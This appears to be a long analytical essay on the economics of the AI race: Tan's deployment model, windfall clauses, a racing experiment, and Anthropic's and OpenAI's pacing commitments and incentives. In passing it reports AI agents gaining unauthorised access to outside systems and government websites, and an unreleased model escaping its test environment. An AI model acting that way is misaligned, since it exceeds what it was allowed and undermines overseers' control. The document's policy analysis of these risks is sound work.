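| 100 | 1.1 | 12.2 | 23.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 112.2 | 223.3 |

Tan calls the range between the first two values the "suicide region", where players deploy although they expect to lose by it. Making ruin ten times worse leaves the first value where it was and raises the second, so the region grows. (Tan's Proposition 3 subtracts the two values in the opposite order, which gives the wrong sign, but the conclusion is right.)

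In this model, both players want to avoid ruin, but each deploys because it expects the other to deploy anyway. If a player is going to face the danger regardless, it would rather have a chance of winning the prize.

Tan's benchmark for society is less convincing because it includes only the two players. It counts ruin twice and the value of the AI once, since each player suffers the whole ruin but they split the value. Including the rest of humanity would add both their losses and whatever they gain from the technology, so the result could be higher or lower than Tan's figure.

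Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result for companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of companies grows, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a critical number, they keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

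Below the critical number, companies expect to gain from success. In some of these markets, giving each company more resources makes the race safer because companies spend part of the money on safety. So competition can push developers into a race at a loss, but it doesn't necessarily do so.

### If a rival might hold back too

The ruin terms cancel only if the follower faces exactly the danger it would have created by leading. That requires a rival that is certain to deploy, as soon and as carelessly as the follower would have. Tan also considers a player that thinks its rival is more dangerous, a case discussed in "The argument that someone worse would build it".

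Suppose instead that when one player holds back, the other deploys with probability *r*, and otherwise nobody does. With no share for the follower, a player now deploys once *W* reaches

(*I* + (1 − *r*)(1 − π)*D*) / π.

If *r* is 0.9, this comes to 2.2 when the loss from ruin is 100 and 12.2 when it is 1,000. So a one-in-ten chance that the rival would also hold back is enough to make the size of the catastrophe matter again. Tan argues that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that reveals the danger, would not slow the race by itself. That follows if *r* is 1, but a disaster that frightened both sides might lower *r* and give each more reason to wait.

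In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) study the choice two countries face before either has committed to racing. Each can develop AI at a normal pace or accelerate by giving less priority to reducing risk. If either accelerates, both bear an expected cost *c*. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the other is first with probability *x*, which is less than one half.

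Accelerating against a restrained rival therefore improves a country's chances by 0.5 − *x*. If coming first instead of second is worth *V*, neither country gains by breaking a mutual restraint as long as

*c* > (0.5 − *x*)*V*.

With a *V* of 10 and an *x* of 0.2, the right-hand side is 3. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100, restraint is stable when accelerating would raise the chance of catastrophe by more than three percentage points. This threshold is lower than the developer's 10% because a country that keeps to the normal pace still has some chance of winning.

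Mutual acceleration is also stable, however large *c* is. Once one country has accelerated, both bear the cost whatever the other does, so the cost cancels out, as it does in Tan's model. The two papers are closer than their titles suggest. Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the situation before a race begins, and that each side should now take its rival's acceleration for granted. This is a claim about *r*, whose value can't be derived from the algebra.

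*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, argues for restraint using an idea close to the acceptance threshold. If the rival pauses, a player can either build alone or pause too, so that nobody builds. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the player prefers to pause when the risk of catastrophe is above 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, that threshold falls to 1%.

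That calculation leaves out the harm from losing to a rival, because a player confident that its rival will pause can be tempted to break the agreement only by the attraction of winning. Fear of losing becomes important when the player doubts that its rival will pause, which is why Abraham and colleagues put so much weight on ways for each side to check what the other is doing.

Developers' public positions are consistent with a race that each would leave only if the others did too. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will bring in embedded outside evaluators on its own but wants any pacing of frontier development to apply across the industry. A company could take that position because it sincerely preferred a mutual slowdown or because it never expected to have to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors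 add that support for common rules need not be public-spirited, since rules that bind everyone also relieve a company of the pressure to keep up.

### Does the winner take everything?

Tan's result also weakens if the player who comes second gets a share of the value. If that share is 40%, players wait until *W* reaches 5.6 instead of 1.1. If it is half, no player deploys just to be first.

The AI market in 2026 does not look winner-take-all. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models fell behind OpenAI's in practical quality in the third quarter, but Anthropic's revenue still grew 45% that quarter, to $16.8 billion. A company that can fall behind for a quarter and still grow that fast has less to fear from second place than Tan's follower does.

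Close competition may reduce the prize for winning, but it may also reduce how much safety a leader can maintain without being overtaken. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, and developers that overtake one another every few months have small leads.

Developers act on what they expect to gain by being first, and today's sales may be a poor guide to that. According to Mowshowitz, the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", which means having AI build better AI, and the prospectus says that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not manage this. If the first company to close the loop keeps widening its lead, the second-place revenues of 2026 will not last. On this reading, Anthropic expects a lot to depend on not being late.

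### A race in the laboratory

There is little evidence about how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports on an online game in which pairs of participants played rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

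Unsafe choices carried a risk only for the winner. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced a 10%, 60% or 90% risk, depending on the group, of losing all their earnings from the game. A winner who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. The rate at 90% is striking because, at that risk, two players who always chose Unsafe in a nine-round race would each earn about 7 points on average, compared with 59 each if both always chose Safe.

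Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The rival's behaviour did predict Unsafe choices. A player whose rival had just chosen Unsafe had roughly twice the odds of doing the same. The researchers looked for this pattern only after their planned tests had failed, so the finding needs to be replicated.

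The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, most clearly when both had chosen Safe in the previous round. That difference was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113).

Each player in the experiment bore their own risk, so in theory they should have responded to it, but many hardly did. This suggests that a race can make people less cautious even when the danger is entirely their own. The experiment doesn't test Tan's cancellation, which requires a shared catastrophe. People playing for £2 may also be more reckless than executives with a company to lose, and because the prize was the same in every group, the results don't show how much a smaller prize would have reduced the risks players took.

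### What the prize is worth at Anthropic

Anthropic's financial reward is unusually easy to see because the company went public in November 2026. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day. By the end of the month, it had fallen closer to $1 trillion.

Anthropic's seven co-founders hold nearly identical stakes of about 240 million shares each, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The $14 billion figure is based on the last private share price. CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* gives the value at the time of the share sale, and Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Creates $166 Billion Fortune For Seven Co-Founders* puts it at about $24 billion each after trading began. Early employees and investors, including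 Amazon and Google, have also made fortunes (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*).

The business behind these valuations had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, and Mowshowitz reports an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter. He explains that the loss of about $80 billion in the first half came from revaluing notes as the company's share price rose. A court that wanted to take back Anthropic's gains would therefore have more to recover than one would expect from the headline loss.

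The prize, *V*, is the difference between winning and holding back, so none of these sums equals it. A founder whose company slowed down would still be extremely rich. The fall in Anthropic's market value after its first day may have cost each founder about $10 billion on paper, and it is hard to believe that any of them would have accepted even a small chance of human extinction to avoid that loss. For people this wealthy, more money to spend on themselves is probably a minor part of the prize.

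Money may be a larger motive for the staff. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, and for someone who is not yet rich, a rise in the share price can pay for a house or an early retirement.

Influence and fame are harder to value in money, and being wealthy does not reduce their value in the way it reduces the value of more money. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to show that careful development can succeed commercially, so that AI companies compete on safety. If that works, the public gains, and the benefit belongs in *B*. But a company with this aim has to stay near the front to achieve it, so even a public-spirited wish for influence gives it a reason to keep pace with its competitors.

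### Does Anthropic's structure shrink the prize?

Anthropic has several arrangements meant to limit the influence of money on its decisions. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that one of them, its status as a public benefit corporation, might lead some investors to discount the stock. A discount would have been good evidence that investors expected the company to give up profits for safety, but nobody can observe what the shares would have sold for without the mission.

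The legal form allows directors to give up some of the gains from being first but doesn't specify how much. In practice, that depends on who controls the company. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as they stay, through a special class of share, and that they and the employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in governing the company. The trust takes over once enough founders have left, and he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

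Founder control protects Anthropic from outside shareholders who want faster growth. They cannot vote the founders out, so the founders could slow down and accept a lower share price. But founder control does not protect against the founders' own wish to win, and everyone who can overrule the trust stands to gain money, influence or both if the company comes first.

Anthropic's founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, notes that the prospectus calls the pledge voluntary and revocable. Breaking it would be embarrassing, so the pledge carries some weight, but no one could enforce it.

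If the founders keep the pledge, its effect depends on what they want the money for. If the whole of *V* is money for their own use, giving away 80% cuts it from 10 to 2, and their threshold falls from about 10% to 3/103, or about 3%. But a donor may care a great deal about the causes that receive the money. People run out of things to buy for themselves long before they run out of diseases to cure, so a dedicated philanthropist could want the next $10 billion more than a selfish billionaire does. The pledge might then leave the founders' threshold unchanged, or even raise it.

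The public would still share in the prize if the pledged money went to things people value, and its own threshold would then rise a little towards the founders'. But the public might not choose the same causes.

### Sharing the prize

A windfall clause goes further than a personal pledge because it commits companies in advance to donating a large part of any enormous profits from AI. If developers cut corners to win those profits, having to share them should make developers more careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) works out how much more careful by adding such a clause to the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

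Let *t* be the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and let *k* measure how much the companies dislike seeing money go to the chosen causes, from 0 (they like it as much as keeping the money) to 1 (they think it as bad as a disaster). The clause multiplies their enmity by

(1 − *t*) / (1 − *tk*).

When *k* is 0.4, a clause that gives away half the prize raises the chance of a safe AI from 10% to only 16% for the leader with a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1. Giving away nine-tenths raises it to 64%, and giving away everything makes the AI completely safe. When *k* is 1, no clause short of giving away everything makes any difference.

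In Tan's model, too, the developers must share much of the value. With the numbers in the earlier table, the suicide region disappears only once the follower gets about 48% of the value if the loss from ruin is 100, and almost exactly half if the loss is 1,000. Tan's other remedy is a large deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys an AI without a safety certificate, but the size of the deposit is soon limited by what a company can pay.

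Companies could still have good reason to sign a windfall clause. Bova and colleagues find that the clause often leaves every company better off, because each gives up part of a prize it may never win in return for a lower chance of disaster. The gain is greatest when the race is most dangerous. They suggest the clause should take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no company makes the sacrifice alone.

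The Anthropic founders' pledge places no obligation on OpenAI or Google, so it gives them no reason to be more careful and does little to reduce what Anthropic would lose if a rival got there first. The founders' behaviour after making it is therefore a poor test of whether the gains from being first drive developers to race.

A clause about profits that bound all the leading developers would be a better test of why they race. If they signed it and then spent more time on safety, money had probably been a large part of the reason. If they signed it and kept racing just as hard, they were more likely racing for influence or fame, which the clause would not limit, or because they did not want a rival they distrusted to win.

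## The argument that someone worse would build it

The formula for the acceptance threshold sets the value of holding back at zero. But a developer that expects a more careless rival to take its place may see going ahead as the cautious choice.

This reasoning helped create several leading AI companies. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk, which court filings later made public, Sam Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI that year. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. In the constitution it published for its Claude models, Anthropic describes its strategy as a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier.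 Musk started xAI in 2023, and Tan notes that he presented it as a corrective to OpenAI and Google.

Dario Amodei made a version of this argument in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", but adds that building it too fast is reckless.

The argument depends on four claims:

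1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not this developer does.
2. If this developer holds back, a rival will take its place.
3. The rival's AI would be more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. By taking part, the developer does not speed up the race enough to cancel the gain in safety.

### How a dangerous rival changes the thresholds

The rival risk, *q*, is the chance of catastrophe if this developer holds back and a rival goes ahead. Suppose the rival is certain to go ahead if the developer holds back. The public then gets the benefit of AI either way, and the chance of catastrophe is *p* if the developer goes ahead and *q* if it doesn't. The public should want the developer to go ahead whenever *p* is below *q*, so its threshold is *q*. If *q* is 15%, the threshold rises from 1% to 15%.

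The developer also wants the private prize, *V*. For the developer, going ahead is worth (1 − *p*)(*B* + *V*) − *pL* and holding back is worth (1 − *q*)*B* − *qL*. Its threshold is therefore

(*V* + *q*(*B* + *L*)) / (*B* + *V* + *L*).

With the earlier values of 1 for *B*, 100 for *L* and 10 for *V*, this comes to about 23% when *q* is 15%.

| If the developer holds back | Public's threshold | Developer's threshold | Difference |
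|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds | 1.0% | 9.9% | 8.9 points |
| A rival builds, and both sides put *q* at 5% | 5.0% | 13.6% | 8.6 points |
| A rival builds, and both sides put *q* at 15% | 15.0% | 22.7% | 7.7 points |
| A rival builds, and the public puts *q* at 5% but the developer at 15% | 5.0% | 22.7% | 17.7 points |

A dangerous rival makes both the developer and the public more willing to go ahead. If they agree on how dangerous the rival is, the difference between them shrinks slightly. It grows only when the developer thinks the rival is more dangerous than the public does. In the last row, about half of the difference comes from the prize and half from their differing beliefs about the rival.

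The public's threshold also has no upper limit. If *q* were 90% and there were no third option, the public should prefer a developer with an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The argument can therefore be used to excuse almost any danger, so a lot depends on whether a third option exists.

### Is someone else sure to build it?

Suppose that a rival steps in with probability *r*, and otherwise nobody builds. The public's threshold is then an average of the two cases:

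*rq* + (1 − *r*)*B* / (*B* + *L*).

If *q* is 15% and a rival has an even chance of stepping in, the threshold is about 8%. The developer can still cite its rivals, but that argument justifies only about half as much risk as before.

The main reason to think *r* is high is that several companies and at least two governments have the money and knowledge to continue. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build the technology first.

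In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) had already argued that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulations change what companies find profitable. That is a fair point about American companies, but it doesn't show that anyone could enforce a rule in China.

The developers' own statements are better evidence against inevitability. Karpf notes that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's call for a slower pace. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that, days earlier, Altman had talked to OpenAI staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. If each of these companies would slow down as long as the others did, the race between them is a failure to coordinate, and none of them can treat the others' speed as fixed. The developers may not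 mean what they say, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) warns that the agreement will be harder to put into practice.

China is the harder case. Amodei wants to keep restricting its access to advanced chips while seeking an agreement on safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads him as saying that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and agrees. But if the lead is that long, no Chinese developer would immediately take the place of an American one that held back.

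An authoritarian government could be a worse developer of AI than an American company, either because it is more likely to lose control of its AI or because it would use a well-controlled AI to oppress people. Many citizens of democracies share the fear of oppression. That fear is a reason to keep AI from such governments, but not a reason for Anthropic to stay ahead of OpenAI.

### Replacing a rival or joining it

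The formula assumes that only one of the two companies will build the AI. In practice, OpenAI keeps building when Anthropic releases a model. If the developer's AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the rival's has a 15% chance, and the two risks are independent, the total risk when both build is about 19%, so the public would have been safer with the rival alone.

A careful developer that joins the race can still reduce the total risk, but only by making the rival more careful. In this example, it would have to cut the rival's risk from 15% to below about 10.5%.

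Amodei thinks Anthropic can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He says this means showing that responsible practices are possible and giving other companies reasons to copy them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he reports, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

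This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly Amodei's own experience, and nobody has measured its effect on safety. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that some applicants praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what recruits care about.

Amodei also admits that a leading company accelerates the field. He writes that a leader can do more to raise other companies' standards, but that the Race to the Top still works to some extent from further back. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to lead. He argues that Anthropic's example draws other companies into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible, and he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. If a company in second place could spread good practices nearly as well as the leader, it would have little excuse for pushing the frontier forward.

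The history of AI companies gives some reason to worry that this argument speeds up development. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Musk started xAI as an alternative to Google and OpenAI. Each group may have been right about the company it distrusted, but each added another competitor. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, going from two teams to five roughly doubles the average chance of disaster.

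### Why those most afraid may race hardest

In Tan's basic model, the cost of ruin does not affect when players deploy, because each would suffer it equally whoever went first. That changes if a player thinks its rival's AI is less likely to be aligned. By going first, the player then also reduces the chance of ruin. Tan calls this extra advantage the saviour premium:

*D*(π_self − π_rival),

where *D* is the cost of ruin to each player and the two πs are the chances that each player's AI is aligned, as the player sees them. If the follower gets no share of the value, the player deploys once the AI is worth

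(*I* − *D*(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self,

where *I* is the cost of deploying.

Suppose deployment has a cost of 1, ruin has a cost of 100, and the player's own AI has a 90% chance of being aligned. A player that thinks its rival's AI is equally safe deploys when its own is worth 1.1. If it believes its AI is half a percentage point more likely to be aligned than the rival's, it deploys at 0.56. If it believes the difference is one point, it deploys an AI that is worth nothing, to stop the rival from deploying first. If ruin has a cost of 1,000, a believed difference of a tenth of a point is enough to make it deploy a worthless AI.

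The more a player fears ruin, the smaller the safety advantage it needs over its rivals before it will rush. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone may race harder than someone who thinks it could only crash the stock market.

The πs are beliefs, and if both players believe they are the safer one, both will rush. A player that really is safer can also lose its advantage by hurrying. Tan assumes that the chance of alignment rises with time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. On that curve, a developer on course for a 90% chance of alignment that cuts its research time by about 18% ends up at 85%. If it hurried to beat a rival whose chance was 85%, it has made the world no safer.

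Tan attributes this kind of reasoning to Altman, Amodei and Musk, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's claim that Anthropic is not trying to be first. The premium is also a reason to hurry only when a rival is close to deploying. A developer with a large lead could spend more time on safety and still deploy first.

### The unilateralist's curse

Too many developers may go ahead even if they all want exactly what the public wants and none is seeking a prize. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg described this problem in 2016 and named it the unilateralist's curse. It arises when each member of a group can take a step alone and the members judge that step differently.

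Suppose that training a certain AI model would be a mistake, and that each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If five developers judge independently, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 41%, and with ten it is 65%. The developer that goes ahead will tend to be the one that most underestimates the danger.

Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position defer to the group. If the five developers went ahead only when a majority thought it was safe, they would make the mistake less than 1% of the time. Real developers read much of the same research, so their errors are probably not independent, which weakens the curse but also makes the majority less reliable.

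Tan treats the saviour premium as a version of the curse, but the curse requires someone to be mistaken, while the premium can give a developer a reason to rush even if it is right about its rival. The two can also reinforce each other. Once one overconfident developer has gone ahead, the other four can each say that holding back is pointless. An observer can then learn very little from their behaviour about how dangerous they think the model is.

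### Who is the safest?

If five developers each think they are the safest, at least four are wrong. Developers know their own precautions in detail but hear mostly about their rivals' failures, so each could easily overestimate how safe it is compared with the others.

OpenAI anticipated part of the problem in its 2018 charter, which promised that the company would stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The promise follows from the argument that someone worse would build it, since a company that joins a race to stop careless developers from winning should be glad to lose to a careful one. But a company will never have to keep the promise if it thinks every rival is less careful than it is.

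The public record does not clearly favour any one company. Agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic have gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Amodei could have used the attack on Hugging Face to make OpenAI look uniquely careless. Instead, he wrote that dismissing it as one company's failure would be a mistake, acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic, and urged every frontier developer to act as if the attack had happened to them. This is some evidence that he does not exaggerate the danger from rivals to excuse his own company, but his admission also weakens any claim that Anthropic is much safer.

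### Bias or a convenient belief

When a developer's estimate of *q* is higher than the public's, the two differ in belief, which is not sender bias in the strict sense, but the effect on what the developer says may be much the same. A developer that thinks the public underestimates its rivals will want less restraint on itself than the public would choose, so it has a reason to make its own AI sound safer. To correct for this, the public would need to know what the developer really thinks of its rivals, as well as how much it wants the prize.

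The belief also suits developers, because a developer that considers its rivals dangerous enough can gain the rewards of building the technology and still think of itself as reducing the risk. It cannot see its rivals' private test results, so it has less evidence to correct wishful thinking about them than about its own models.

Outside evaluators with access to several companies could supply some of that evidence. In his September essay, Amodei commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He reports in November that they have begun work and that a White House accord advocated similar steps across the industry. If the same evaluators worked inside every frontier developer, the public could get an estimate of *q* from people who don't benefit from a high one. A developer that sincerely believed its rivals were more dangerous should expect such evidence to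 persuade the public, so it should want its rivals to let the evaluators in.

### Would they stop if their rivals had to?

A developer that goes ahead only because of its rivals should be willing to stop once they have to stop too. Suppose its AI has a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe. In the running example, the developer goes ahead if a rival with a 15% risk would replace it, because its threshold is then about 23%. If a binding rule stops everyone, its threshold falls to about 10%, and it prefers to stop. But with a prize of 20 instead of 10, its threshold under the rule would be about 17%, and it would still want to go ahead. A developer with a large enough prize might cite its rivals as a reason to go ahead, but still resist a rule that stopped them too, or look for ways around it.

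Several companies have written the argument into their safety frameworks, the published policies that set out which dangers they test for and how they will respond. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce that it is relaxing the requirements, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once had a similar provision.

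In February 2026 Anthropic revised that policy and dropped its commitment to stop training when it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to match or surpass competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it leads the race and its leaders consider the risk of catastrophe significant.

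These clauses are reasonable but incomplete. The public's threshold rises when a rival is more dangerous, so the public might also want a developer to relax a rule that only held back the more careful company. By the same logic, a developer should become stricter when its rivals are careful or far behind. Anthropic's revised policy partly does this, while OpenAI's clause only allows rules to be loosened.

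The larger problem is that each company judges for itself whether the conditions apply, so two developers could each relax their safeguards in response to the other. Observers don't even agree on who is leading. Karpf wrote in September that Anthropic was winning the race, while Mowshowitz thought its models had fallen behind OpenAI's in practical quality that quarter.

### What Anthropic offers alone

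The September essay sets out three steps, but Anthropic committed unilaterally to only one, embedded evaluators, who check what a company does without slowing it down. The limits on speed come in the other two steps, which depend on agreement among companies in democratic countries and then among governments, including authoritarian ones. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support.

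In November Anthropic added a small limit of its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with less and less human involvement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow longer. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

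Parekh adds that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic has adopted. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but now thinks slowing to 85 would be a more accurate comparison.

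Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and the most dangerous levels of capability. Over six generations, waits of 14 days under Anthropic's own limit would add up to 12 weeks, and waits of 60 to 90 days under the legal limit would add up to 12 to 18 months. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. By that standard the legal limit might achieve something, but Anthropic's falls far short. Even the longer waits would probably delay progress by less than their full length, because researchers could keep working with older models.

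The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 fits a developer that would accept a serious delay only if its rivals did too, but it also fits a company that wanted to look cautious and doubted that Congress would act. Anthropic's lobbying helps somewhat in distinguishing the two. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) calls for mandatory third-party testing of frontier models and for government power to block the release of dangerous ones, and it promises substantial financial backing for Anthropic's legislative proposals. Such rules would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals, and money spent on getting them passed is better evidence of sincerity than an essay. Critics suspect that calls for regulation serve established companies, which is discussed in "Estimating the size and direction of the bias".

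### What OpenAI has done and proposed

OpenAI has slowed down without waiting for anyone to require the same of its rivals. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

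In September OpenAI again paused training its most advanced models, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the company also held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

These pauses are hard to explain if a developer always thinks someone worse will take its place. They show that OpenAI has some limit of its own, at least after an alarming incident and under political pressure. How much OpenAI gave up is harder to judge. It says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but Siddiqui reports that earlier that month the company was so short of computing capacity that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive ChatGPT plan. A pause in training may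 be a smaller sacrifice when other parts of the business need the computers.

On 30 November, the day Anthropic's waiting period made the news, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they describe building smarter AI as imperative, but they would require a company to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI wants shared rules because cautious companies would otherwise fall behind. The proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

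Altman and Brockman write that they would rather give up superintelligence than lose human control over the future by building it. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Taken literally, both statements imply that some dangers are too great for a worse rival to justify. Neither gives a numerical risk threshold, so an outsider could not tell when either company had broken its word.

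The companies have made a little more progress on how to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. He published OpenAI's figures and admitted that they give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, as quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Four days after the Altman–Brockman proposal, Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate.

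Kaplan also explained why he doubts the measure would work as a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. Companies could game it, and a limit would push them to focus more on reinforcement learning. These objections are sensible, because a company that stayed under the limit while its models became far more capable would have given up very little.

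In this exchange, one rival gave away something of value and the other did the same in return. A promise to slow down if everyone else does requires much less of a developer. The promise will be tested only when there is an agreement to sign, with numerical terms and someone to check that they are met.

### Should careful employees leave?

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, urged employees who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. An employee can apply the companies' own argument to their job and answer that if they resign, someone less careful will replace them.

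The claim that a replacement will appear may be weaker for a leading researcher than for a company. Few people can do the most difficult work, so a company that loses several of them may slow down. Having them on staff also helps a company recruit and look responsible. Amodei's account of hiring supports this argument, perhaps more than he intended, because if companies change their practices to attract people who care about safety, they should also notice when those people refuse to work for them. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI's talk of a pause followed resignations and widely shared warnings from former researchers, though it also followed security incidents at the company, so the resignations may not have been decisive.

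Employees who stay can see evidence that outsiders cannot, and they can object before a model is trained or released. They can also act together. Constantin lists a July appeal by 1,134 staff of OpenAI and other AI companies among those that preceded the Altman–Brockman proposal. If all the careful people left, the companies would lose their internal critics, and their AI might become more likely to cause a catastrophe.

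The effect of a resignation depends on the employee's job. A company may slow down if it loses someone who makes its models more capable, but if it loses someone who tests them for danger, it may continue at the same speed while knowing less about how dangerous they are.

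## How much catastrophic risk each side will accept

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said Coxon was right about the danger, but he did not resign himself. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

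Hubinger's 10% figure is his estimate of the chance of extinction, *p*, not his acceptance threshold, *p*\*, which is how likely a catastrophe would have to become before he stopped.

### What AI leaders have said

Leaders' estimates are hard to compare because they describe different events. In a 2023 interview, Dario Amodei gave a 10% to 25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" (quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). Nolan paraphrases this as the probability that AI destroys humanity, which is narrower. A collapse of civilisation could leave many survivors, possibly including the people who run AI companies.

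Hubinger's claim is about human extinction within a set period. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", but he said the risk from current models is low and his concern is future systems that can improve themselves. State of AI notes that most headlines left this out. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, describes the 10% as the chance without proper safeguards. If Hubinger meant it that way, his estimate of the actual risk could be lower.

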